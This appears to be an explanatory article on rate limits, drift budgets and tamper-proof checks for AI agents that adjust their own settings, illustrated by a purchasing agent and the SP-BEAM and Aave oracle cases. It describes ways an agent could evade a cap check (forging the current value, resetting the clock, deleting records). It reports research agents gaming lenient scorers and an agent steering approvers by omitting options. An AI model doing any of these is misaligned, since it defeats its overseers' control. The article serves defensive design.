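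Suppose the firms receive a report on the agent every 30 days, meet to decide on a change up to 30 days later, and take another 7 days to make it. They could need up to 67 days in total, which doubles to 134 with a safety margin. If the agent can change its cap every 14 days, it must be unable to raise the cap from $1,000 to $5,000 in ten changes. The step limit s must then satisfy (1 + s)¹⁰ < 5, which puts it below about 17.5 percent. The firms' limit of 10 percent meets this requirement and gives them 224 days of warning.

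However, the warning time shrinks as the cap rises. From $3,000, the agent needs six changes to reach $5,000, which gives 70 days of warning and almost no margin. From $4,000, it needs three changes, and the warning falls to 28 days. The firms should therefore calculate the warning time from the highest cap they expect in normal use. If that is $3,000, a step limit of 5 percent would give them 140 days.

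A single rate limit can also protect some settings much more than others. The Lux package applies the same limit to all six settings. Lowering the maximum stake from 5 billion LUX to its bound of 1 million would take 81 changes, or about three years. Raising the uptime requirement from 80 to 95 percent takes two changes, so validators may have only 14 days of warning. The package protects existing validators by holding each one to the terms in force when it locked up its stake, so an increase in the requirement affects only later stakes.

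Several combinations of step and interval give almost the same average speed, but the changes are easier to notice in some than in others. An increase of 33 percent every six weeks is close to 10 percent every two weeks or 0.68 percent a day. On the daily schedule, the agent would need nearly 240 changes to reach $5,000, and the first would raise the cap by less than $7. Reviewers would probably stop reading notices about changes that small. On the six-weekly schedule, it would need only six changes, each large enough to prompt debate. A sensible minimum interval is at least as long as the time between reviews, so that at most one change goes unexamined. The firms do not meet this standard, because the agent can make two or three changes between monthly reports.

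The Lux developers chose 14 days because it was the minimum lock-up period, so nobody could lock and release a stake within one interval. But validators can vote to cut the lock-up period to one hour immediately, while the 14-day interval stays fixed in the program. An interval based on another setting needs recalculating when that setting changes.

SP-BEAM leaves the least time to react. When it started, ordinary votes took effect only after an 18-hour delay, and the April proposal could take effect only between 14:00 and 21:00 UTC on weekdays. If a corrective vote had the same restriction and passed just after 03:00 on a Friday, its delay would end just after that day's window closed. It would then take effect at 14:00 on Monday, 83 hours after it passed. The operator needs 96 hours to move a rate from 2 to 30 percent, so only 13 hours would remain to notice the problem, draft a proposal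 and win the vote. Token holders can respond faster by voting to disable the module, which is not subject to the delay, according to an overview that the risk-analysis group blockanalitica wrote with Sky. This would prevent further steps, but an ordinary vote would still be needed to bring the rate back down.

### Tightening at once, loosening slowly

A rate limit that applies equally to increases and reductions would also slow people down when they need to cut the agent's cap in an emergency. The usual solution is an asymmetric rule, like the firms' own, that delays only changes that loosen the limit. The Gambling Commission's rules, as worded from 30 September 2026, use a version of this for customers' own limits. The operator must apply a reduction immediately unless a technical failure prevents it. An increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours, and only if the customer confirms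 it at the end of that period. The confirmation adds protection beyond the delay, because a request made in a bad moment lapses unless the customer still wants it the next day.

The argument for the rule is that a mistake in one direction does more harm than a mistake in the other. A proposal for Spark, a lending project connected with Sky, applies this argument to emergency freezes. It would let any one of four key holders trigger a freeze because, according to the text on Goverland, a mistaken freeze is "bounded and reversible" and a delayed one would be worse.

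For each parameter, the designer has to decide which direction is dangerous. An increase is not always dangerous, since raising the number of signatures an order needs tightens the rules. In the Lux package, validators can lower the minimum stake at once but can raise it only by 10 percent at a time, because a higher minimum keeps people out. The limit is meant to stop a majority from quickly excluding everyone else.

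A cap that can fall quickly but rise only slowly may take a long time to recover from a false alarm. If the agent cuts its cap from $1,000 to $100, it needs 25 increases to return, which takes 48 weeks. Anyone who can trigger false alarms could therefore disrupt purchasing for most of a year. A lower bound of $500 would shorten the longest recovery to eight increases, or 14 weeks. The firms could also give a person the power to restore the earlier cap in one step after reviewing the alarm, but the rate limit would not restrict that power.

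If a cut restarted the clock for increases, somebody could block all increases by trimming the cap by one dollar every 13 days. The firms' rule avoids this because it counts 14 days from the last increase.

### When nobody knows which direction is safer

For some parameters, neither a higher nor a lower value is clearly safer. A cautiously low alert threshold may produce so many alerts that people ignore them. A high Sky savings rate costs the system money, but a low one may lead people to sell USDS and push its price below a dollar. Blockanalitica lists both profitability and a stable price among the benchmarks for setting rates, and these can conflict.

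SP-BEAM applies the same step limit and interval to increases and decreases. This is a reasonable default when both carry similar risks, but it prevents a quick emergency cut. Disabling the module freezes a rate at its current value, which may also be harmful if the market keeps moving.

A stricter approach is to treat every uncertain change as a loosening one. Zhang and Zhang always let an agent give up authority, but require evidence before it gains any or makes what they call an incomparable change, such as swapping access to a local password for access to a remote service. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, built a check for an agent's configuration file that blocks the agent from changing five protected fields, because the check cannot always tell a narrower value from a wider one. Blocking all changes is easy to enforce and suits settings that rarely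 need to change, but it would be a poor fit for an interest rate that has to follow the market.

If people know a safe value in the middle of the range, a better option is to slow moves away from that value and allow immediate moves towards it. For example, an alert threshold that works well at ten complaints could move away from ten by only one complaint a month, but return to ten at once from either side. If nobody knows a safe value, slowing changes in both directions at least gives people time to see what one change does before the next.

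### The cost of adapting too slowly

Tighter limits give more warning but also keep the system at outdated values for longer. The harm from this delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If the firms suddenly need a cap of $3,000 for the holiday season, the agent needs 12 increases, which take 22 weeks, and the season will be over by then. Until the cap is high enough, people have to sign the larger orders by hand, which is a nuisance but still lets the firms buy what they need.

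*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the general trade-off for AI agents. Broad permissions give an agent authority its task doesn't need, and narrow ones produce more requests for approval. Zhang and Zhang warn of consent fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they approve them without properly considering them. A cap that sends 50 orders a day to a manager may therefore give less protection than one that sends five.

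Delay can do more harm in financial systems. Before SP-BEAM, Sky changed its rates through votes held every other week. According to blockanalitica, this schedule could lead to larger adjustments in volatile markets, and extra votes between the regular ones took considerable work. Blockanalitica doesn't estimate the losses from delay, and as a collaborator on the overview it had some reason to present SP-BEAM favorably.

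Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (February 2025) proposed raising the fee on one type of loan from 12 to 20 percent in a single move. SP-BEAM did not cover this loan type when it started, but its step limit would have split such an increase into two moves at least 16 hours apart. The proposal would also have cut the wait between increases in the loan type's debt ceiling from 16 hours to 30 minutes. Owners who find a rate limit too slow may weaken it, so a limit they can tolerate in a crisis may protect better than a stricter one that they remove.

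Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to combine tight everyday limits with occasional flexibility. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can temporarily gain more within a range set by its owner. Each increase is a lease that draws on a limited budget that refills gradually. The agent's authority returns to the baseline when the lease expires, the agent releases it, or the budget runs out. If legitimate demand persists, the owner may approve a higher baseline.

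For the purchasing agent, a two-day lease on a $4,000 order cap could cover a seasonal order without 22 weeks of preparation. At 40 orders a month, it would expose the firms to about three orders of that size, or $12,000. But the firms would have no warning time, because the agent reaches the higher cap in one move. They would rely on the short duration, the budget and the fixed ceiling for protection, so they would need to be confident in all three.

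## Placing the check where the AI system cannot change it

The limits on the purchasing agent's cap work only if every change to the cap goes through the acceptance check and the agent cannot change the check or the records the check uses. The comparisons are simple, so most of the design work is deciding who may write to the cap, the check and its records.

### The check, step by step

Suppose the agent last raised its cap on 1 March, and on 15 March it asks to go from $1,000 to $1,100. A program outside the agent handles the request in this order:

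1. Lock the record of the cap, so that two requests cannot pass at the same time.
2. Read the current cap and the date of the last increase from that record, and the time from a clock that the agent cannot set.
3. Test the range. The new value must be a number between 100 and 5,000.
4. Compare the new value with the current one. If it is lower, the change is a cut, and the program goes straight to step 7.
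5. Test the step. The new value may be at most 1.1 times the current one, which is $1,100.
6. Test the interval. At least 14 days must have passed since the last increase.
7. Write the new cap and, after an increase, its date, in a single operation.
8. Log the request, the values used and the result. Rejected requests go in the log too.

The agent supplies only the proposed value, and the program must read everything else from places the agent cannot write to. If the agent could write the current value, it could enter 4,600 and then ask for 5,000, an increase of less than 10 percent. If it could set the clock, it could move the date forward two weeks after each increase and make all 17 increases in a few minutes instead of 32 weeks. It could also avoid the wait by deleting the date of the last increase if the program treated a missing date as permission, so the program should reject the request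 when that date is missing. The agent can safely read all of these records, because knowing when its next increase is permitted does not let it make the increase sooner.

The tool that pays for orders must also read the cap from the protected record. If it used a copy in the agent's memory, the agent could spend above the cap without requesting any change.

A crash during step 7 could leave the new cap in place with the old date, and the agent could then raise the cap again immediately. Ma and Wu avoid this by storing each change as one log entry and rebuilding the settings from the log after a crash. They interrupted their simulated robot-training runs at 24 points for each of ten random seeds, and all 240 runs recovered the right outcome. In 30 of them, the planning program made the same request twice because the crash came before the system had saved the answer. A repeated request for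 a higher cap does no harm, since the check tests it again, but a repeated payment would cost the firms money.

### Adding up the changes with a drift budget

The steps above test each change separately. A *drift budget* adds a test of the running total of changes before step 7. Once the budget runs out, a person has to approve any further change. The total belongs in the protected record with the cap and the date. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* describes the budget only as a limit on cumulative parameter changes, so the designer has to decide what to add up.

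The check can measure a value's distance from its starting point or the sum of all its movements, and the two can differ a great deal. If the agent moves its cap back and forth between $1,000 and $1,100 for a year, the cap is never more than $100 from where it started, but the increases alone add up to about $2,600.

The net change in quality is easy to confuse with the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *SAHOO* (2026), which presents a scheme for safeguarding systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, bounds expected drift by a constant times this sum. It then gives the sum a growth rate of √C over C cycles when the changes average zero, but that rate applies to the net change. If quality goes up or down by one point at random in each cycle, the net change after 100 cycles is typically about 10 points, while the sizes add up to exactly 100. A designer who used √C to limit the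 sum would set the limit about ten times too low in this case.

For a single parameter, a budget on distance is equivalent to a range, since staying within $500 of $1,000 means staying between $500 and $1,500. A budget is more useful when it covers several parameters at once. The firms' possible loss before anyone notices a problem is roughly proportional to the product of the cap, the number of orders a day and the number of complaints that triggers an alert. If each rises by 30 percent, the possible loss is multiplied by 1.3³, or about 2.2, although no single setting has moved far.

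The firms can limit the product by charging each increase its logarithm:

Σ ln(new value / old value) ≤ 0.5

The sum covers increases in all three settings, and decreases do not lower it. The possible loss can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, before a person renews the budget. An increase of 10 percent adds about 0.095 to the sum, so the agent can make five such increases across the three settings but needs a renewal before making a sixth.

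If the budget renewed itself every year, the possible loss could grow twelvefold in five years. Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem with their allowance for statistical errors, because the lifetime guarantee no longer holds if the allowance is restarted without a separate argument. Whoever renews the firms' budget should therefore compare the settings with both last year's values and the values the firms originally approved.

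Researchers who study model training also use the term, but for something weaker. *STABLE* (2026), a training method for models that learn one task after another, measures how far the weights move during the first task, without restricting them, and sets the budget from that measurement. When later training exceeds the budget, the method pulls the weights back more strongly but does not refuse the update. This may work well for preserving what a model has learned, but it would have two weaknesses as a safeguard. The training process would enforce its own limit, and a system whose weights moved a lot during the measuring period would get a larger budget.

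*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead selects training data so that the predicted side effects on other tasks stay within a budget. Measured drift tended to rise as the budget loosened in one setting (rank correlation 0.48) and to fall in another (−0.74). The budget limits only the predicted side effects, and the paper does not claim that it certifies the final model. This is a known difficulty with limiting behaviour through weights, and it doesn't arise for a spending cap.

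*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* reports preliminary figures in which half of the proposals were rejected and no violation was adopted. These figures do not establish whether a drift budget works, and the paper calls for a study with at least 50 rounds of modification per run. Even then, a count of zero violations would mean little if the same layer filtered the proposals and counted the violations.

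### A written instruction to the model

The easiest place to put the limit is the agent's prompt, with an instruction such as "Do not raise your cap by more than 10 percent, or more than once in 14 days." This prevents some accidental violations, but it fails if the model doesn't apply the instruction, gets the arithmetic or the date wrong, or makes an exception. It also fails if the agent can edit the instruction, as any agent that maintains its own instruction file can.

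*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* compares a written policy with enforcement outside the model. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, judged 300 invented banking cases under each of four conditions, first with only a written policy and then with outside enforcement added. For each case, the model could approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline, and had to give reasons.

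In the enforced version, fixed rules called gates decided some cases without the model. For example, a transaction above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7 went straight to escalation. Another gate could overrule the model's answer when too much information was missing. Three more measures controlled how the model reached its other decisions, for instance by rejecting reasons that were too short or repetitive.

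| Result | Written policy only | With outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrals with too little content to help a reviewer | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Correct decisions when information was missing | 33.1% | 38.8% |

The first row looks better than it is because the gates decided 32.7 percent of the cases, and the scoring automatically gave their deferrals full marks. About 41 percent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself had too little content. The difference in this row is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, because the model deferred few cases under the written policy. The corresponding difference with missing information is significant after the same correction.

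The gates may account for part of the rise in accuracy, because fixed rules about risk, warning flags and missing information defined the correct answers, and the gates use the same quantities. But the gates cannot explain the whole rise. Even if they decided all their cases correctly, the remaining decisions must have been right at least 86 percent of the time, compared with at most 63 percent for the same cases under the written policy. It is unclear which of the other measures helped.

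Outside enforcement therefore mainly takes decisions away from the model, and the study gives little reason to think that it makes a model better at following a policy. Taking decisions away is enough for a numeric limit, because comparing 1,150 with 1,100 needs no judgment and the firms can remove the entire decision from the model. The comparison also gives the same result however the agent words its request, whereas rewording a case changed a third of the decisions under the written policy.

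### A separate process with the only write permission

In the second arrangement, the agent runs under an account that may read the cap and send requests. The check runs under a different account, the only one that may change the cap. This stops the agent from changing the cap directly, however its prompt, memory or weights have changed. It assumes that the operating system enforces the permissions, that the agent has no administrator rights, and that the checking program has no bug that an unusual request could trigger. It does not stop an agent from splitting a large order into small ones.

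The same separation can work for a group of AI systems that change their common rules. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports a test of this with six AI modules, three using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three using GPT-4. The modules judged six designs for Byzantine consensus, which lets computers reach agreement even if some are faulty or dishonest. Each module used its own criterion, such as simplicity, cost or the quality of the proofs.

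The group accepted none of the six designs when every module had a veto, and all six when the researchers averaged the modules' scores and required at least 0.6. The modules then wrote their own rule, which accepted two. It excluded a design if another was at least as good for every module and better for at least one, if any module rated it too far below that module's favourite, or if a specific technical objection remained unanswered.

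The modules next proposed new values for settings in this rule, such as how far a design could fall below a module's favourite. A change needed at least four of six votes and had to pass checks outside the group. These checks required, for instance, that the new rule still reach a decision in a limited number of rounds and never accept a design that failed the hard requirements. Five modules approved the change, it passed the checks, and the group then accepted three designs.

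This was a single run with a single change. Nobody tried to manipulate the process, and the researchers did not formally prove that future changes would respect the checks. The safeguard against unsuitable designs also had nothing to reject, because all six designs had met the hard requirements before the modules saw them. The result shows the arrangement can be built, but gives little evidence of how it would hold up under pressure. Still, the division of powers is sensible. The modules voted to make their own rule more permissive, and if five of the six had wanted something dangerous, only the outside checks could have stopped them.

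### A change format that cannot express edits to the checker

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) describes an open-source program for running agents. The part that proposes improvements can submit changes only in a format with terms for policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category of action. The format has no terms for the tests, the limits or the program that judges the proposals, so it cannot express a request to weaken them.

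For the purchasing agent, the format could consist of a number and a setting chosen from a short list. The catalogue in Ma and Wu's testbed is stricter, because the planner cannot supply a number. Unlike a filter that looks for forbidden words, either format stops out-of-scope requests without having to recognise them. But this works only if the agent has no other way to make changes. If the agent can also open a command line on the same machine with permission to edit the check, the format gives no protection. A purchasing agent that may write new tools needs particular care, because a tool can do things that the format cannot describe.

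Soni's system classifies each change as tightening or loosening, regardless of how the proposer describes it. A tightening change that passes the tests can take effect automatically, but a loosening one always needs human approval. The system also discards any proposal whose measured effect differs from the predicted one. In the demonstration, it lowered its threshold for notifying people from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval.

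That change counted as tightening under the system's definition, but it may not have made people safer, because a low alert threshold can produce more notices than people will read. Automatic tightening is safe only if nothing important depends on the setting staying above some level, so the setting needs a lower bound too.

Soni tested the barrier around the agent's actions more thoroughly than the change format. An action can run only with a single-use token that the control program issues for that exact action. A checking program examined all 291 reachable states in a small model of this control logic and found none in which an action ran without a token. To confirm that the checking program could detect faults, Soni ran it on three deliberately broken versions of the logic, and it found the violation in each. In a separate test, none of 432 malicious instructions planted in an agent's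 input caused a real action.

These results cover the design of the control logic, with recorded runs as a partial check on the actual code. They do not cover the learned component that assigns the risk scores. Soni also tested his own system, which he acknowledges is a limitation. He had planned an open challenge for outside attackers but had no results from it when he wrote the paper.

Sending every loosening change to a person also leaves a gap, because the agent chooses what the person sees. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) argue that an agent can follow every formal rule and still steer decisions by leaving out options or presenting them selectively. The purchasing agent might propose one higher cap after another, each of which could look reasonable on its own, and never suggest a faster way to get signatures. The researchers propose having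 a process outside the agent generate the options. The firms could do the same by asking someone else to list alternatives before they approve an increase.

### A protected kernel

Ganesan's research agent uses the broadest of the four arrangements. Its kernel, a core program that the agent cannot write to, contains everything that would let the agent change its own grade: the scoring programs, hidden test data, spending limits, version history and rules for accepting changes. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls, so the record does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

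For the firms, the kernel would hold the acceptance check, its records and the payment credentials. It would also hold the tests for new instructions and tools, because a check on one number cannot cover those changes. This protects the whole procedure for judging changes, assuming the barrier around the kernel holds and the tests inside it measure the right thing.

Ganesan's acceptance rules show how far numeric limits can go in judging changes that are not themselves numbers:

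- A proposal may change at most 12 files and must leave every kernel file identical, byte for byte.
- The new version's score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of test tasks.
- Its cost may be at most 1.5 times that of the old version.
- A gain of more than 0.3 goes to a person for review, because such a large jump may be a sign that something is wrong with the scoring.

Only one change that the system had derived from its own experience reached this stage. It consisted of four notes drawn from 16 earlier runs, such as a reminder not to repeat searches that had already failed. With the notes, the score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the other stayed at 1.000, but the cost was 2.02 times as high, so the kernel rejected the change. The kernel applied its cost limit correctly, but the proposal was harmless, so this result doesn't show what would happen with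 a harmful one.

The agents exploited weaknesses in what the kernel measured, without having to change the kernel itself. On four occasions they got credit by exploiting a lenient scoring program, usually within one round of work. In two of these cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or messages before Ganesan found it in the scores. He attributes the later improvement to hidden test data and better-tested scoring programs, not to stricter instructions.

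In a later run, an agent wrote the scoring program for its own task, and the program ranked better solutions below worse ones. The kernel tested the program on known examples, another agent tried to break it, and a third independently checked the final answer, but none of these checks caught the error. A protected check keeps enforcing a mistake until a person finds it. If the firms had typed 50,000 instead of 5,000 as the ceiling, a kernel would have protected the wrong number too.

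### Whether a capable system could get round any check

All four arrangements rely on software, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find a flaw that the designers missed. Giving the system fewer ways to reach the check is a better defense than making the check more elaborate, since a longer program usually has more flaws.

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the permissions it needs for its job. The purchasing agent needs to read catalogues, draft orders and request changes to its cap, but not to log in to the machine that runs the check, create accounts or hold the password for the firms' bank. *Isolation* means running the agent where it can reach other programs and files only through a few controlled channels. Ganesan runs each agent in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment for one program. The container excludes the kernel, the hidden tests and the credentials,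 and its network connection is off by default.

With these measures in place, a capable agent does not have permission to raise its own cap, even if it has a good argument for doing so. To raise it, the agent would need to find a flaw in the isolation or in the program that receives its requests, or persuade a person or another program to act for it. The firms can examine these few routes much more easily than they can predict everything the agent might think of.

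However, isolation also depends on software and on people configuring it correctly, and there is little evidence on how well it works. *Towards Selection as Power* assumes an agent that knows the entire system, has unlimited computing power and learns from one run to the next, but cannot directly change the rules. Permissions and isolation have to enforce that limit, and tests that assume it holds cannot show whether they do. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a container or read hidden data, but he did not search the agents' records systematically for such attempts, and he describes the result as an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate.

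The firms should therefore plan for the possibility that the agent defeats the check. A program on another machine could regularly compare the cap in use with the log of accepted changes, and freeze payments if the two don't match. The bank's limit of $40,000 a month would still apply, as long as the agent's credentials can't change it. Both safeguards are more useful if they don't share an administrator password with the check, because otherwise one stolen password could disable all three.

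Least privilege can also slow work down, because an agent that cannot install software will sometimes have to wait for a person to do it. Each exception granted to save time gives the agent another possible route to the check, which the firms then have to examine. Some access is unavoidable, since a purchasing agent has to be able to spend money. The firms can keep it from setting its own spending cap, but not from placing bad orders below that cap.

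## How limits fail in operation and how to test for it

A check that nobody can tamper with may still accept a change it should reject, or reject one it should accept. The best-documented such faults come from automated lending systems on blockchains. Auditors found several in Sky's SP-BEAM before it launched. On Aave, another lending system, a rate limit on an automatic update contributed to borrowers losing about $1 million in March 2026. The checks in both systems serve the same purpose as the purchasing agent's.

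### What the auditors found in SP-BEAM

SP-BEAM's operator can change the fees on different types of loan and two savings rates, within limits that Sky's token holders set and can reset. The operator sends the new yearly rates in a batch. For each one, the program checks that it is within the allowed range, and then that it is not too far from the current rate. If the new rate passes both checks, the program settles the interest owed at the old rate and writes the new one. All the rates share one waiting period, so after any batch the operator has to wait before sending another.

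Sky hired the security firm ChainSecurity to examine the code. *Code Assessment of the SP-BEAM Module Smart Contracts* (2025) assumes that a malicious operator should be able to choose bad rates within the limits but do nothing worse. The firm reported three faults and rated all of them low in severity.

One fault let the operator get round the step limit. Suppose a savings rate stands at 10 percent, with a step limit of 10 percentage points and a maximum of 30 percent. Reaching the maximum should take two batches with a wait between them. But the operator could list the same rate twice in one batch, first at 20 percent and then at 30. The program checked the entries in turn and accepted both, because each raised the rate by only 10 points. The designers had meant the limit to apply to each batch, but the code applied it to each entry. Sky corrected this by requiring the entries to be in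 ascending order of their identifiers, which rules out repeats.

Another fault let an operator restart the waiting time without changing any rates. The program rejected an empty batch but accepted one that listed the current rates as the new ones. Sky accepted this risk and left the code unchanged. The risk is small with a single operator, who could prevent changes by not sending any. If there are several operators, one could block the others by sending such a batch whenever the wait ended, until Sky removed that operator's access.

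The third fault let an operator block a new type of loan that token holders had approved. Before the system set up the loan type, the operator could give it a rate. The setup program would then fail because it required that no rate be set. Sky fixed this by making SP-BEAM reject any loan type that has no configured limits.

ChainSecurity also pointed out that the shared clock can delay a needed correction. Raising a savings rate costs Sky money, while raising a loan fee brings money in. If the operator raises a savings rate in the morning and sees in the afternoon that Sky's surplus is too thin, it has to wait before raising loan fees to help. The auditors recorded this as a note and advised the operator to prepare batches carefully. Exempting risk-reducing changes from the wait, as the firms do with cuts, would be more reliable.

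A different problem arose when a value was already outside its range. In the auditors' example, a savings rate is at 10 percent when its range changes to 12 to 14 percent, and each change to the rate is limited to 1 point. The program would reject any new rate, because every value in the range is at least 2 points away. Sky changed the program to treat the current rate as if it were at the nearest bound. The operator can now raise the rate to 12 percent, but also to 13, a rise of 3 points despite the 1-point limit. The auditors noted that such jumps remain possible. This is probably an acceptable way to keep the rate from getting stuck, as long as whoever changes a range knows that doing so can permit a jump.

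### How a price limit on Aave triggered liquidations

Borrowers on Aave deposit cryptocurrency as collateral for loans in other cryptocurrencies. An account's *health factor* is the value of its collateral, after a safety discount, divided by its debt. When the factor falls below 1, anyone may carry out a *liquidation* by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus.

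The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that represents ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) on which the holder earns rewards. The rewards build up inside the token, so its exchange rate against stETH, the token it wraps, rises by a small fraction of a percent each week. Many holders borrow ETH against wstETH. Because the two prices normally move together, Aave allows larger loans for this pair through its "efficiency mode" (E-Mode). With a larger loan, a small fall in the recorded price of wstETH is enough to cause a liquidation.

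An *oracle* supplies outside data, such as prices, to a blockchain program. Aave's Correlated Asset Price Oracle (CAPO) caps the exchange rate that Aave will recognise, so that an attacker who briefly inflates the rate can't borrow against value that does not exist. The cap is

cap = R × (1 + g × t)

where R is a reference ratio, t is the number of years since the reference date, and g is the growth allowed per year. If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap.

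People had to update these values by hand and rarely did. Chaos Labs (2025), in *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, proposed automating the updates. Chaos Labs, then a risk manager for Aave, argued that a cap with an old reference date drifts far above the real rate, which lets an attacker inflate the reported rate further.

According to *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an incident report by LlamaRisk, Aave's other risk manager, the vote that authorised the new software took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026. The software sent its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. It had calculated R as 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier, and set the reference date to match. But the R stored in the contract was 1.1572 and could rise by at most 3 percent every three days, so the contract rejected the new ratio.

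The software had a fallback for this situation, which Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700K in liquidations* (2026) describes based on posts by Omer Goldberg, a co-founder of Chaos Labs. The software queried the contract for the highest ratio it would accept, about 1.1919, and submitted that. The contract had no corresponding limit on the date, so the date moved all the way to 3 March.

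| | Before the update | Intended | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio R | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference date | Early 2024 | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Resulting cap | About 1.39 | About 1.23 | About 1.194 |

The formula gives the first two caps in the table when yearly growth is set to 9.68 percent, the figure Chaos Labs gave for wstETH in 2025. The live rate was about 1.229. An R of 1.1919 would have been safe with an old date, because the formula would have added more than a year of growth to it. But the date was only one week old, so the formula added about 0.002. The step limit held the rise in R to exactly 3 percent, but the cap, which was the number that affected borrowers, fell by about 14 percent in a single update.

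The resulting price was about 2.85 percent too low, according to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026). Accounts with a health factor below 1.0288 became open to liquidation, and liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 of them. The single update reached both affected Aave markets, Core and Prime, because they share one price feed for wstETH, as the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* had pointed out. The liquidations totaled $26 million, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

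The borrowers lost much less than $26 million, because the liquidations also paid off their debts. For each $100 of debt a liquidator repaid, Aave handed over wstETH worth about $104, which it had valued at $101, including the bonus. LlamaRisk estimated the borrowers' total loss at $1.03 million. *Post-Mortem* divides the liquidation proceeds into about 382 ETH from the wrong price and 116 ETH from bonuses and fees. None of Aave's loans went unpaid as a result.

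All 47 liquidations took place within about two minutes. LlamaRisk reports that Chaos Labs had paused its automatic updates by 13:13 and found the cause by 14:11, and that people restored the correct price at 15:53, just over four hours after the update. The three-day interval did not help the borrowers, because it would only have delayed a second update and the first one did all the damage.

### The dispute over responsibility

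In *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs attributed the incident to the contract's different constraints on the ratio and the date, and denied that the design of either CAPO or its own software was flawed. LlamaRisk (2026), in *Post-Mortem*, replied that the contract's 3 percent limit was known and unchanging. Software that computes updates for a contract has to keep them within the contract's limits, so LlamaRisk placed the root cause in the software.

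In *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the oracle's operator but described the incident as a gap between two components in an unusual case. Nobody had updated the ratio for over a year, so it needed to rise by 6.1 percent. With regular updates, it would move by less than a tenth of a percent each week and never come near the limit.

That is true of regular updates, but it is a poor defence of the first one. Chaos Labs had proposed the automation because the reference values were old, so a large first correction was the most predictable case. LlamaRisk's argument about testing is stronger, because the fault would have occurred on every attempt and a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have shown that the cap was below the live rate. LlamaRisk did have an interest in the outcome, since it asked in the same reply for the power to co-sign changes.

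Aave's members also disagreed about who should pay. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* proposed refunding the borrowers from Aave's treasury. The net cost was about 317 ETH after recoveries from several parties who had profited. One commenter supported the refund but wanted the responsible contractor to repay the treasury, because a contractor who never pays for mistakes has less reason to test carefully.

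Chaos Labs planned for the software to choose a reference date that fitted whatever ratio the contract would accept, and to check that a proposed cap was above the current rate with some allowance for growth. People would take over when a correction needed too many steps. But Chaos Labs announced its departure within a month, and LlamaRisk (2026), in *LlamaRisk: Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*, said that it would take over the work. LlamaRisk later reported that changes by the risk managers now need two signatures, its own and that of Aave Labs. LlamaRisk (2026), in *[ARFC] Renew LlamaRisk as Risk Service Provider* lists the automated oracle infrastructure among the things Aave lost with the departure, so the planned remedies may never have run.

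### Values that have to move together

The reference ratio and date are *linked* parameters, since neither means anything without the other. A check that limits one but not the other can turn a correct proposal into a harmful change. The purchasing agent's alerts could have the same problem. For example, an alert might freeze purchasing after 10 complaints in 30 days, and the agent might propose changing this to 60 complaints in 180 days, which is the same rate over a longer period. If a 10 percent step limit cuts the 60 to 11 but nothing limits the period, the alert will go off after 11 complaints in 180 days. Two complaints a month, far below the original threshold, would then be enough to stop all purchases.

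The simplest rule is to accept or reject linked values together. On Aave, a rejection would have left the cap at about 1.39, which was too loose but would not have liquidated anyone. Cutting a proposal down to the nearest permitted value is safe only when that value makes sense by itself. Ma and Wu's simulated robot clips each setting this way, so a designer who copies the method should look for linked settings first.

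Rejecting an update also carries a risk, because the old values stay in place and may keep getting worse. In an April proposal, LlamaRisk (2026) listed 21 other Aave caps with old reference dates, some more than 800 days in the past. The cap for the token sUSDe was 52 percent above the token's real exchange rate, a danger that automation was supposed to remove.

Another possibility is to move both values part of the way. Chaos Labs' remedy amounts to solving the formula for the date. With R at 1.1919 and growth of 9.68 percent a year, a reference date about 122 days in the past gives the intended cap of 1.23. The exchange rate was already above 1.1919 by that date, so the pair doesn't match the historical record, but the cap is right. The rate was last near 1.1919 in early 2025, and the contract rules that LlamaRisk describes require a reference date within the last 180 days. If the same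 rules applied in March, the two limits together ruled out every historically accurate update.

Those rules also require a date later than the stored one and a ratio no higher than the current exchange rate, and the faulty update met both requirements. The rules guard against a cap that is too high, but none checks whether the resulting cap is too low compared with the current rate. So a designer should limit the cap as well as the inputs used to calculate it, in this case by rejecting any update that moves the cap too far.

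A looser step limit would not have solved the problem. Chaos Labs' original proposal allowed the ratio to rise by 5 percent every 14 days. With that limit, R would have reached about 1.215 and the cap would still have been about 1 percent too low.

When an attacker inflates the live rate, CAPO protects Aave by holding the cap below it, so a test that forbids any cap below the live rate would be too strict. Chaos Labs gave this as its reason for doubting a proposal to pause liquidations after a sudden fall in the recorded price. A safer test would compare a new cap with exchange rates from the past several days, which are harder to manipulate than a single reading.

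The incident also counts against the common assumption that tightening a limit is always safe. Lowering a price cap counts as tightening because it gives borrowers less room, so a rule that delays only loosening changes would have let this update through immediately.

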